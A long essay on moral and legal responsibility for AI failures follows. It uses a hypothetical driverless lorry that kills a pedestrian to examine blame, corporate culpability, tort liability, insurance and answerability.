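This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine's independence excuses everyone behind it. Whether it closes the gap depends on why the driver with epilepsy is blameworthy. He deserves blame, more plausibly, because he took a risk that he had no good reason to impose on other people. If his doctor had judged his seizures to be under control and cleared him to drive, he would deserve much less blame, and perhaps none. Knowing that an accident was possible does not seem enough to make him blameworthy, because all motorists know that cars can kill. Every motorist would then be to blame for every accident, including the driver whose brakes failed without warning.

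So tracing leads back to someone who deserves blame only if the earlier choice was unjustified. In the careful-lorry case, the developer and the haulage firm knew, as every haulage firm does, that a lorry might someday kill someone. They tested and maintained the lorry properly, and a human driver might have been more dangerous. The chapter names the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious candidate for punishment, which seems harsh on someone who has bought an approved car and used it as instructed. It concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The careful-lorry case suggests that a gap can also remain where people foresaw the general danger and acted reasonably.

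A related objection is that Danaher sets the standard for blame too high. He holds that retributive blame requires at least gross negligence, which excludes ordinary carelessness. But a person can deserve some blame without deserving prison. If ordinary negligence is enough, many more AI failures will have someone to blame, such as an engineer who skipped a routine test or a manager who ignored a complaint. Danaher considers going further and treating the creation of any highly autonomous machine as reckless. He rejects this because people do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way, and because punishing designers for machine behaviour they could not reasonably have expected would be unfair.

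Another proposal is a rule that makes senior managers responsible for what their robots do, as military commanders can be for what their troops do. Managers who had accepted the rule in advance could hardly complain when it was applied, and they would have a reason to be careful. Danaher answers with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Many people think the verdict was unjust. Even if a rule settles in advance who will be punished, an innocent person punished under it does not deserve the punishment.

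### Whether the company can be culpable

If no individual deserves enough blame, perhaps the company does. The philosopher Philip Pettit discussed a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company's checks and management were extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault for a penalty that seemed to fit the disaster. Pettit concluded that holding companies responsible is the only way to avoid such a shortfall in blame.

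He also argued that a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Da Silva reproduces his example of a three-person committee that votes on a pay cut. The same could happen in a variation on the lorry case in which the developer's safety committee has agreed to release the software only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| Member | Do the cameras work well at night? | Are the braking tests sufficient? | Can the overseers react in time? | Would this member release it? |
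|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Release |

All three committee members think the software is unsafe, yet the committee releases it. After a crash, each can truthfully say they voted against some part of the case for release. The company made the decision in a way that none of them did. All three do seem to be at fault for accepting a foolish procedure and not speaking up when they saw the result, but that is a lesser fault than deciding to put a dangerous lorry on the road.

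Pettit argues that a company can be responsible because it faces significant choices, can judge them on the evidence and has control over what it does. The public seems to find this natural, given that Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the company about as much as the human. Punishing a company is harder than blaming it, because it cannot feel pain and a fine may fall on shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, fines for banks did not satisfy people, who wanted individual bankers punished.

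Corporate blame is most useful where an organisation was careless but no single member was very careless. A company that rewarded speed, discouraged bad news and split its safety work among teams that never spoke to one another could be seriously culpable even if each employee had made only small mistakes. In the careful-lorry case, treating the developer as an agent that can be blamed still leaves no one at fault, because the companies also met the proper standard.

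Christian List, who developed the theory of group agents with Pettit, has suggested treating AI systems similarly. If an AI system could meet the conditions for responsibility, it would itself be responsible. If it could not, someone else would have to accept strict liability for the harm it does, which List regards as second best. Strict liability would get the family compensated without establishing that anyone deserves blame.

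### Philosophers who deny that there is a gap

Several philosophers think the problem rests on a mistake. Peter Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage". As Da Silva summarises his view, AI systems do not really cause harm independently of the people who develop and use them, so the harm results from those people's recklessness or malice. This is probably true of many real failures, but it is too strong as a general claim because it implies that a developer who has taken every reasonable precaution must still have been reckless or malicious.

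Johannes Himmelreich holds that a responsibility gap exists only if something with only minimal agency, such as a robot, did the harmful thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. He argues that gaps are rarer than people think, because on a proper description of the case somebody usually had enough control. His last condition is a useful test for the lorry. If an attentive human driver could easily have missed the pedestrian in the dark, that driver would not have deserved blame, so the software leaves no gap and the death would be an ordinary accident. If any competent driver would have seen the pedestrian and braked, something does seem to be missing, because a human who made that mistake would probably have been careless, and software cannot be careless.

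Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility includes several practices, some of which still apply when blame does not. For example, people can ask a company for its reasons even if nobody there deserves punishment. Maximilian Kiener goes further and claims that responsibility for AI is abundant. Da Silva replies to pluralists such as Tigard that giving someone an explanation does not make anyone culpable if nobody was. He is right, though a victim's family may still want an explanation more than someone to blame.

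Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some harm from autonomous machines is blameless, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They are more concerned about "control gaps", where a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. On this view, the first question about the lorry is whether it was safe enough to be on the road. This shift in focus is useful because engineers can make a lorry safer, and regulators can ban it, without first finding someone to blame.

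Danaher could agree with Hindriks and Veluwenkamp that nobody deserves blame for the death in the careful-lorry case. They differ on whether to call that a gap, and on how much it matters that the family may still want to see someone punished.

### What an unmet wish to punish could lead to

Danaher predicts three consequences. People may punish someone who does not deserve it, they may lose trust in the law, and opponents of retributive punishment may find a new audience.

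Danaher worried that manufacturers might design humanlike robots so that people would blame the robot instead of the company. In Lima and colleagues' studies of hiring and medicine, however, people who blamed the system did not blame its developer any less. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that a human supervisor protects a manufacturer from blame better than a humanlike robot would. This fits Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

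If courts keep acquitting everyone after robots kill people, the public may stop respecting the courts, and some may take revenge themselves. This prediction draws on work by Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban, who think most people share fairly fixed intuitions about who deserves punishment. Critics reply that such intuitions vary between cultures and can change. If so, people might come to accept that nobody is to blame for these deaths, much as they do when a storm kills someone. There is little evidence either way so far, and attacks on a few cars do not show that trust in the courts has fallen.

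Danaher's third consequence is a problem only for retributivists. A society in which machines often cause harm and nobody deserves punishment might pay more attention to preventing further deaths. Cogley thinks this might be good, given how many philosophers have serious doubts about retribution.

Some responsibility gaps may even be welcome. Da Silva describes a later paper in which Danaher considers tragic choices, where every option does serious harm. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might choose correctly and still feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that burden, even if nobody were then responsible for the death. But Danaher thinks people should sometimes bear that burden themselves. If the hospital used a machine, it would still be responsible for that decision and for the priorities the machine follows. The argument has little to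 do with the lorry, because its failure to stop involved no tragic choice.

The handbook chapter claims more modestly that a gap need not be a disaster. Punishment helps prevent further wrongs and affirms the worth of the victim, but there are other ways to do both. A programmer may be able to correct the fault, and a funeral honours the person who died. The point about prevention is convincing. The funeral is a weaker example, because the family arranges it themselves and may want the company to acknowledge what happened.

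### Where blame still fits

None of this excuses people who knew that a system was dangerous and used it anyway. Killoran and Park report that families of dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over an algorithm called nH Predict. The families allege that the algorithm led UnitedHealth to deny care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew it was wrong 90% of the time but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was ongoing when Killoran and Park wrote about it in April 2026. If the allegations are true, the people who kept the algorithm in use resemble the texting driver, because they knew about the danger, could have stopped, and put something less important ahead of other people's health. It would not matter that nobody could predict which patient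 the algorithm would fail next.

People can also deserve blame for deceiving others about a system. Suppose the lorry's software had done badly in its night tests, and a manager at the developer deleted the results before selling the software. The haulage firm would have sent the lorry out in good faith. The manager would deserve blame for the deception even if the lorry never hit anyone, and much more if it did. The manager's conduct would be easy to understand and condemn, even though the software would be as hard to predict as in the original case.

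Some people and companies deserve blame for AI failures, most clearly when they were reckless or deceptive, and probably also when they were negligent. But desert does not work as a general test of what should happen after a failure, because sometimes nobody deserves blame, and sometimes the blame anyone deserves is far smaller than the harm. The family of someone killed by a careful lorry driver faces the same funeral costs as the family of someone killed by a reckless company.

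## Liability and who must pay

When a lorry kills a pedestrian, the family must pay the resulting bills unless somebody else is liable. The haulage firm or the developer could be liable without deserving to suffer, so the family may still get money in the careful-lorry case, even though nobody is to blame.

### Owing money without deserving to suffer

The philosopher Jeff McMahan separates liability from desert by asking when people may harm someone in self-defence. In *The basis of moral liability to defensive killing*, he borrows the word "liable" from legal theory to describe a person whose actions mean that killing him would neither wrong him nor violate his rights. He argued in 2011 that this liability depends on what the harm achieves. On his view, an attacker who has dropped his knife and surrendered may deserve punishment but is no longer liable to defensive harm, because hurting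 him would protect nobody.

McMahan also thinks that someone can be liable without being culpable. He discusses a conscientious driver whose car unexpectedly goes out of control and will kill a pedestrian unless he destroys it, which would kill the driver. She has done nothing culpable, but she chose to drive for her own purposes, which exposed the pedestrian to a tiny risk, and he did nothing to bring the situation about. McMahan concludes that, other things being equal, she should bear the consequences of her choice. Many people will find this hard to accept when she would die, but easier when she would only have to pay money, which is usually all that a court orders in a tort case (a private lawsuit over a wrong such as careless injury).

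The same article criticises a principle under which people may intentionally harm or deprive someone only if she deserves it. Because an order to pay compensation deprives the payer, the principle would rule out strict liability and much ordinary negligence liability, which requires a faulty act but not a culpable person. John Gardner and François Tanguay-Renaud, who developed the principle, replied that a court does not aim at the payer's loss, which is a side effect of getting the victim paid. McMahan answers that a criminal who shoots a police officer to escape arrest could say the same about the officer's death. His answer is fair, but the reply does point to a real difference between compensation and punishment. A company can buy insurance that pays its victims, and the money helps them just as much, but a murderer may not hire someone else to serve his prison sentence.

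### Compensatory and punitive damages

Damages are the money a court orders a defendant to pay. Compensatory damages depend on the size of the loss. If a crash costs a family £2 million, the liable company owes £2 million whether its engineers were slightly careless or reckless. Punitive damages are a further sum a court adds because the defendant behaved especially badly. Ripstein notes in *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* that they are very rare outside the United States. In 2025, a US jury awarded them against Tesla over a fatal crash.

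Punitive damages make desert relevant again, because the compensatory award already covers the loss and only the defendant's conduct can explain the extra money. A jury would have good reason to award them in the case where the manager deleted the lorry's bad test results, but no reason in the original case, where the companies were careful. They are an odd kind of punishment, though, because the injured person receives the money and the court does not need the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires.

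One can also defend punitive damages without appealing to desert. A company that harms ten people and loses only one lawsuit has paid for a tenth of the damage, so a court might multiply the award to make carelessness unprofitable. But the right amount would then depend on how often the company had escaped paying, and a fairly innocent mistake that was hard to detect could cost it more than cruel conduct that was easy to prove. Most people who want a company punished probably have something closer to desert in mind.

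### What the family would have to prove

The family's most obvious claim is negligence. They would have to show that, more probably than not, a company owed the pedestrian a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the death. A defendant who did his best can still be negligent. In the leading case, which Ripstein describes, a farmer's hayrick was at risk of catching fire. His attempt to reduce the danger made it worse, and the fire spread to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that such a person might be forgiven in "the courts of heaven", but that his accidents were no less troublesome to his neighbours. A small AI company whose engineers did their best could lose in the same way. In the careful-lorry case, however,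 the claim fails because everyone took reasonable care.

A negligence claim can also fail even when somebody was careless. Danaher reports the legal scholar Ryan Calo's argument that many legal tests require the injury to be reasonably foreseeable, while learning systems do things their makers did not expect. This is a smaller problem if a court asks only whether the developer could foresee that its lorry might fail to detect a pedestrian. Proving causation may be harder. Suppose the developer and the integrator both made careless mistakes, and nobody can tell which mistake killed the pedestrian. Courts have faced a similar problem when two hunters fired carelessly towards a third and a single pellet hit him in the eye. According to Ripstein, most common-law courts outside the UK hold both hunters liable unless one can show that the pellet was not his. A similar rule for software would help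 victims' families and give each company a reason to keep records that could clear it.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another commits. An employer usually has to pay if an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee well. Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, compares this to parents' moral duty to pay for a window that their children have broken. If a human driver had been texting at the wheel of the lorry, the haulage firm would have to pay. But the lorry has no driver, and software that is not a legal person cannot commit a legal wrong. Danaher mentions vicarious liability as one way to compensate victims, and legislators could extend it to the software by treating it as if it were an employee. They would then have to define what counts as a wrong by software, perhaps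 by asking whether a competent human driver would have seen the pedestrian and braked. If so, the family would win even though no human had been careless.

Strict liability for defective products removes the need to prove carelessness, but the family must still prove a defect. In a leading Californian case, a cola bottle exploded and injured someone, and there was no evidence of negligent manufacture. An exploding bottle plainly differs from the others on the shelf, but the lorry's software is probably the same in every lorry of its model, so the family would have to argue that the whole design was defective. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. The family's chances would depend on how easily rival systems could have detected the pedestrian. The European Union's new Product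 Liability Directive expressly covers software, but it still requires claimants to prove a defect.

Courts impose a stricter rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Such activities remain very dangerous even when everyone takes proper care, and most people never engage in them. Someone hurt by flying rock does not have to show that the blasters were careless or their explosives defective. This rule would help the family in the lorry case most, but a court would probably refuse to apply it, because lorries are common and a driverless one may be no more dangerous than any other. The comparison with explosives fits the most powerful AI models better, and some scholars want strict liability for the laboratories that develop these models.

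In 1972 the legal theorist George Fletcher proposed a broader test, under which people should pay for harm when they impose risks on others that those others do not impose in return. A lorry endangers a pedestrian far more than a pedestrian endangers a lorry, so the pedestrian's family would win. But the family of anyone killed by a careful human lorry driver would also win. A legislator who accepted Fletcher's test would therefore have to change the law for all lorries.

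Some proposals address accidents in which nobody was careless. *Liability for Robots* describes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. Under this rule, the robot's operator or the victim bears the cost if they were negligent, and the manufacturer bears it if neither was. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes that manufacturers finance compensation for bodily injuries without inquiry into fault. Both proposals would compensate the family in the careful-lorry case.

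### Why anyone should have to pay

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, observed that societies knowingly accept some accidents. A speed limit of 5 miles per hour would save many lives, but food would spoil on the way to the shops and ambulances would arrive too late. Economists therefore want rules that lead people to take precautions when these are worth their cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes that courts ask which party was in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result, rather than work out for themselves which precautions are worthwhile. That party, usually called the cheapest cost avoider, should pay for the accidents and decide which precautions to take.

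Barabander (2021), in *Horse Cases, the Cheapest Cost Avoider Rule, and Liability*, finds that when horses injure people, courts apply the cheapest cost avoider rule by looking at what the owner and the rider each knew and could control. He concludes that for highly autonomous vehicles, the cheapest cost avoider will almost always be the manufacturer. Pedestrians can take precautions such as wearing bright clothes, but they have no way to retrain the driving software.

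Strict liability can also affect how often companies do something dangerous. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* that, under negligence, people who take proper care will do too much of a risky activity because they don't have to pay for accidents. Suppose that an extra night trip earns the haulage firm £30 but carries an expected accident cost of £40, even with every sensible precaution. Under negligence the firm makes the trip because it would not have to pay for an accident, but under strict liability it would expect to lose £10, so it doesn't make the trip.

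The benefits of strict liability may be smaller once most vehicles drive themselves. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell finds in his model that strict manufacturer liability would tend to leave accident risks where they would be with no liability at all. He proposes a new form of strict liability in which the damages go to the state. This may be a good way to reduce accidents, but it would leave a bereaved family with nothing from the lawsuit. The proposal also exposes a general weakness of the economic account, which has no deep reason to give the money to the victim. The judge and economist Richard Posner accepted this and thought that victims receive damages only as an incentive to sue.

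Corrective justice theorists think a tort case is about what the wrongdoer owes the victim. Ernest Weinrib, drawing on Aristotle, argues that a wrong and the injury it causes are one event connecting the person who did it with the person who suffered it, so the wrongdoer must repair the injury for that particular victim. John Gardner made a similar point with a lunch appointment. Someone who promised to arrive at noon and is running late should still turn up at 12:15, because the reasons for keeping the promise still apply. Likewise, a company that breached its duty not to injure a pedestrian should do the next best thing and repair the injury.

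This explains well why the money should go to the family, but it can make liability depend heavily on luck. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, quotes Jeremy Waldron's story of two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on safely. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, and the $5 million claim bankrupts Fate. Most drivers are as lucky as Fortune nearly all the time. A US government study in 1970 reported that a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., made at least nine errors in five minutes.

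Keating would reduce the effect of luck by charging accidents to organised activities instead of individuals. A firm with a thousand lorries can expect a certain number of crashes and include their cost in its prices, so no single mistake need ruin anyone. This seems fairer than bankrupting Fate, and it suits AI systems well, because one company may run the same software in thousands of vehicles. It also departs considerably from Weinrib's theory. A careful company has not wronged the pedestrian as a careless one has, so the family in the careful-lorry case gets little help from corrective justice, at least in his version.

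Tony Honoré's idea of outcome responsibility helps them more. He argued that people who control a situation from which they may gain should also bear the losses it produces. They cannot take credit for good results and disown bad ones. *Outcome Responsibility* (Zellentin, 2018) discusses a bonfire lit with all the usual precautions. An unexpected gust of wind carries sparks onto the neighbour's shed, which burns down. The person who lit the fire is not to blame, but most people would expect him to apologise and pay for the shed. He took a reasonable risk, and the haulage firm took a similar one when it sent out the lorry, knowing that lorries sometimes kill people.

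Honoré thought that a system of strict liability is fair only if it is impartial, reciprocal and beneficial over time to the people it covers. A large company that earns money from thousands of trips has little reason to call strict liability unfair by this test. His argument is weaker for individuals. He claimed that even unusually clumsy people benefit from being treated as responsible, because others then respect them as competent. Stephen Perry objected that a wish to be seen as competent does not justify a general practice of making people pay. Honoré's principle also leaves open how to divide the bill for the lorry. The developer, the haulage firm and the customer whose freight it carried all hoped to gain from the trip, though only the first two had much control over it.

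*Moral and Legal Responsibility* (1990), a doctoral dissertation, objects to any liability without fault, arguing that the law does not respect people as beings who make choices if they cannot predict when they will have to pay. This objection is reasonable when a freak accident ruins an individual. It is weaker for a haulage firm, which cannot predict which pedestrians its lorries will hit but can estimate how many and decide whether the business is still worth running.

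A more recent account, civil recourse theory, began with Zipursky's *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice* (2003), and he later developed it with John Goldberg. They argue that because the state forbids people to take revenge, it owes them a lawful way to act against those who have wronged them. On their view, the wrongdoer has no duty to pay damages until the victim sues and wins. This makes sense of cases in which money repairs very little, such as the death of a child, because a lawsuit still lets the parents confront the company and demand something from it.

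Posner and Calabresi both thought the theory empty because it does not help a judge decide who should win or how much they should get. New Zealand is a more serious difficulty because it has replaced personal injury lawsuits with a public insurance scheme, so injured people there can neither take revenge nor sue. If the state owes everyone a way to act against wrongdoers, New Zealand is violating its citizens' rights. That is hard to believe, since the scheme pays people who could never have won a lawsuit. The theory also starts from a wrong, so it too offers little to a family whom nobody has wronged.

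### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose that a haulage firm's lorry has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident, and that the accident would do £2 million of harm. The expected harm is 1% of £2 million, or £20,000 a year. A better night camera would halve the chance and so prevent £10,000 of expected harm a year. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for such cases in 1947. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

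*B* < *P* × *L*

If a camera only halves the risk of an accident, *P* is the reduction in that risk, which is half a percentage point. The camera then prevents £10,000 of expected harm a year. If it costs £12,000 a year, the firm is not negligent for doing without it, and the victim of an accident bears the £2 million loss. Under strict liability the firm would have to pay the £2 million, but it still would not buy the camera, because it would be spending £12,000 to save £10,000. Negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care in this case and differ only in who bears the loss.

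This calculation treats a death as a cost like any other. Keating thinks businesses that endanger life should spend more on safety than this calculation would justify, and a jury may agree with him. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) list secrecy, exaggerated safety claims and a manufacturer's own cost-benefit analysis among the factors that make jurors less sympathetic to the manufacturer. A firm that worked out that the camera was not worth buying could therefore look worse in court than one that never considered it. That seems a bad incentive, because the firm that did the calculation is more likely to buy the camera when the price falls.

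### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose the price falls to £6,000 a year. The camera is then worth buying, since it still prevents £10,000 of expected harm. A rich firm will buy it under strict liability, but a firm that owns only £500,000 will not, because it can never lose more than it has.

| Under strict liability | Firm that can pay in full | Firm that owns £500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can pay after an accident | £2,000,000 | £500,000 |
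| Expected payment per year without the camera | £20,000 | £5,000 |
| Expected payment per year with the camera | £10,000 | £2,500 |
| What the camera saves the firm per year | £10,000 | £2,500 |
| Does it buy the camera for £6,000? | Yes | No |

The poorer firm goes without the camera, its lorry is twice as likely to hit someone, and a victim can recover at most a quarter of the loss. Negligence encourages care slightly better. A firm that buys the camera has met the standard and owes nothing after an accident, so the camera saves it the whole £5,000, which is still less than the camera's £6,000 price. But if the camera cost £4,000, the poorer firm would buy it under negligence and not under strict liability.

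The usual answer is compulsory insurance: the law can forbid the firm to run its lorry without cover for the full £2 million. An insurer that charged exactly what it expected to pay out would charge £20,000 a year without the camera and £10,000 with it. The firm would then buy the camera, because spending £6,000 on it would save £10,000 in premiums. The victim would also be paid in full. Real premiums include the insurer's costs and profit, but the principle is the same.

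This works only if the insurer can check that the camera is fitted and knows roughly how much it helps. Insurers have long records of crashes by human drivers. They have much less data on a new driving system, and an update can suddenly change how it behaves. If the insurer cannot tell safe software from dangerous software, it may charge every firm the same premium, which would leave firms with no financial reason to buy the camera. Compulsory insurance would still compensate victims, but it could leave the roads more dangerous than they need to be.

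The problem is likely to be worse for AI than for haulage. A lorry crash usually hurts only a few people, while one fault in a widely used model could harm thousands on the same day, and the damages could exceed both the developer's assets and the limit of its insurance policy. A small AI company can also go bankrupt before its victims have recovered anything. A large company might put its riskiest product into a subsidiary that owns very little. Legislators can respond by requiring more insurance or by making parent companies pay, but insurers may be unwilling to sell enough cover for the largest harms.

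Holmes would have avoided much of this by having people insure themselves against injury. He thought lawsuits compensated people very inefficiently, because much of the money goes to legal costs and only those injured by a wrongdoer who can afford to pay receive anything. New Zealand's public compensation scheme meets this objection, but a careless company that does not have to pay its victims has less reason to become careful, unless regulators or the scheme's own charges provide another.

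### What a payment leaves out

A family can receive full compensation and still not know why the lorry failed to stop. Strict liability is the best rule for the family's finances, but it may make this more likely. A family that does not have to prove carelessness has less need to examine the developer's tests, and an insurer may pay quickly without anyone checking the lorry's logs.

Honoré thought that someone who accidentally trips a stranger owes an apology and a hand up, even though he is not to blame. But a company can pay a large sum without admitting that it did anything, and its lawyers will often advise it to pay while formally denying liability. The money will be enough for some families, but others will feel that the company has treated the death as a business expense.

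Courts cannot put a sensible price on some harms. They can calculate lost wages fairly well, but any figure for the loss of a parent is partly arbitrary. Courts also refuse to award damages for some losses that are easy to price. Posner discusses island businesses that lose their customers after somebody carelessly damages the only bridge. The businesses generally cannot recover their losses, because they did not own the bridge. If a driverless lorry had hit it, the bridge's owner might have a claim, but a café that closed for lack of customers would not.

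Most tort cases end in a settlement before trial. This saves both sides time and money, and a grieving family may be glad to avoid a public hearing. But the company can make silence a condition of payment. If the family has discovered that the lorry's cameras fail in a certain kind of rain, the agreement may stop them from telling anyone, and other firms may keep running the same lorries in that weather.

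## Answerability and who must explain

A family that has accepted a settlement may still want someone to tell them why the lorry did not stop. An engineer might explain that the software misclassified the pedestrian as a shadow, but the family may also be asking why the company thought the lorry was safe enough to run at night. Answerability is mainly about justifying decisions like this one, and about who must do so and to whom.

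### What counts as an answer

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, says that being morally responsible for something means being open, in principle, to demands to justify it. Someone can ask what caused a man to be short, but it makes no sense to ask him to justify his height, because it does not depend on what he thinks he has reason to do. Smith takes much of this from T. M. Scanlon, who tied responsibility to attitudes that are sensitive to a person's judgements about reasons. People can also be answerable for things they did not deliberately choose. An engineer who never thought about pedestrians crossing away from a junction may have to answer for that oversight, because what people overlook often reflects what they consider important.

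An answer therefore differs from a witness's report. A bystander can describe the crash as well as anyone, but only the people who sent the lorry out can say what reasons they saw for doing so. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, John Gardner distinguishes two forms of such an explanation. Someone who offers a justification claims to have acted for adequate reasons, while someone who offers an excuse concedes that the reasons were inadequate and explains the act less directly.

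Whether someone owes an explanation also depends on who is asking. *Holding others responsible* quotes Gary Watson's description of responsibility as a "triadic relationship", in which an individual or group is responsible to others for something. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, develops the same idea for criminal law. He also connects what people must answer for afterwards with what they had a duty to look after beforehand. In England a parent may have to answer in court for a child's truancy because the parent had a duty to get the child to school. The lorry's developer likewise owes the family an account of its night tests, because it had a duty to make the software safe for people like the pedestrian. It does not owe that account to a rival company that is merely curious.

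### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

In 1996, Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, attributability means that an action reflects something morally important about the person, while accountability means that others may make demands of the person and respond negatively if the person ignores them. David Shoemaker added answerability as a third kind in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and Smith's reply uses the same main title. Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, ties each kind to a different feature of a person, according to Talbert's (2016) review of the same name. The table applies the three kinds to a manager who releases driving software too early.

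| Kind | What people assess | Typical responses | The manager who releases too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character: what the person cares about and is committed to | Admiration or disdain | Colleagues think the manager greedy |
| Answerability | Judgement: how the person weighed the reasons for and against | Approval or disapproval | The board asks why the manager did not wait for more tests |
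| Accountability | Regard: how the person takes account of others | Gratitude or anger | The family is angry that their safety counted for so little |

Shoemaker's "accountability" is narrower than the everyday word, which usually covers explaining and paying as well.

Shoemaker separates the three because some people seem to be responsible in one way and not in another. A psychopath may be cruel, and so a fitting target of disdain, yet be unable to see other people's interests as reasons. On Shoemaker's view it makes little sense to ask such a person "why did you do this instead of that?", because they could not have weighed one side of the choice. Smith thinks that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that the rest is a matter of how serious the fault was. In one of Shoemaker's examples, a husband gives his wife carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary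 and misses her hints about what she would like. In another, a husband has several affairs and his wife swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker finds a different kind of responsibility in each story. Smith replies that in both the husband must answer for what his conduct shows about his priorities, and that the affairs show something much worse.

The dispute matters less for AI failures than it might seem, since both philosophers agree that people can be asked for the reasons behind their decisions. Shoemaker's division has a practical advantage, because a family can ask the developer for its reasons before deciding whether to be angry. But both accounts make answerability depend on a person's judgement, so it is unclear how either would help a family when everyone's judgement was sound.

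### Having to answer without being at fault

In *Strict Liability and Strict Responsibility*, R. A. Duff (2024) distinguishes responsibility from liability in criminal law. A person is responsible if called to answer for an offence, and liable if they cannot offer a defence that clears them. "Liable" here means open to conviction or blame, rather than owing compensation. Someone can therefore admit responsibility and still avoid blame by offering an adequate defence.

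In everyday life, people are often expected to answer for harm they caused without fault. A guest who opens a door and knocks over a vase that somebody has just put behind it has done nothing wrong, but the host will still expect an explanation and an apology, and would be annoyed if the guest said the vase was none of their concern. Once the guest explains, blame would be unfair. Criminal courts normally require more before anyone has to answer, because the prosecution must prove a guilty state of mind as well as the damage. English law makes some exceptions. For example, a shop that sells unsafe food has to answer for it without proof of carelessness, but it can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

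A similar rule for AI would be attractive because the company holds the test results and logs, so it could show that it took care much more easily than a bereaved family could show that it didn't. But a careful company with poor records might be convicted, which is a strong reason to keep any such rule out of the law on serious crimes.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further with what he calls strict moral answerability. On his account, two conditions are together enough to make someone answerable for a harm:

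1. The person caused the harm or contributed causally to it.
2. The person had an obligation beforehand to guard against that type of harm.

Neither condition requires fault. Someone can take every precaution they were obliged to take, cause the harm through bad luck and still have to answer for it. Answerability differs from strict liability because a person who shows that they took proper care has answered and escapes blame, whereas a strictly liable company must pay however careful it was.

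### Williams's lorry driver

Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams, who imagined a lorry driver running over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, a painful feeling about having done it oneself. A bystander may be horrified by the death, but the driver will also wish that his own actions had not led to it. People would normally try to comfort him by saying it wasn't his fault, yet they would think worse of him if he needed no comforting.

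Kiener gets from that feeling to a duty by using the idea behind Gardner's late lunch guest, that a reason someone fails to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver met his obligation to take care but did not achieve what the care was for. Kiener argues that he must not dismiss the death as bad luck unrelated to him, because that would insult the family and harm them further. The next best thing is for the driver to acknowledge his part, explain how the death happened and what care he took, and assure the parents that he takes their child's life seriously. They have a right to ask for this even if they already know he was careful, since hearing it from him is different from reading it in a police report.

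Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what people think about such cases, and says it is not conclusive. The step from Gardner is a little awkward because it treats a driver who did everything required of him as having fallen short. It seems simpler to say that the driver always had a reason not to hit the child, whatever he could have known, and that this reason was still unmet after the accident. It is harder to show that the parents may demand what a decent driver would do. A neighbour ought to visit the parents too, but they could hardly demand it.

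Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. The driver never saw any reason to hit a child, and he has no reason to change how he makes decisions, so the death reflects nothing about his judgement. On this view, we could ask him for little more than any witness could tell us.

Most people would blame the driver if he refused to speak to the parents at all. Shoemaker could reply that the accident gave the driver a new duty of decency without making him responsible for the death. Kiener says it makes no difference to his argument whether the duty is new or old. That seems right for the driver, but the passer-by who called the ambulance could also have a duty of decency without owing any account of their own driving. Kiener's two conditions explain why the parents can ask the driver for something more, so his view is stronger, at least for people who choose to run a dangerous machine. It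 does not follow that answerability is all there is to moral responsibility. Zimmerman (2016), in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, rejects that wider claim, and one can agree with him and still think the driver should talk to the parents.

### Too many people to ask

When the lorry drives itself, nobody is in the driver's position, but many people meet Kiener's conditions. In the careful-lorry case, they include the engineers who trained the software, the testers, the integrator that fitted the sensors, the haulage firm and the officials who authorised the lorry. They all helped to put it on that road and had some obligation to guard against collisions. The darkness also contributed, but it doesn't meet the conditions because it can't have obligations. The customer who booked the load contributed too, but had at most a slight duty to prevent crashes.

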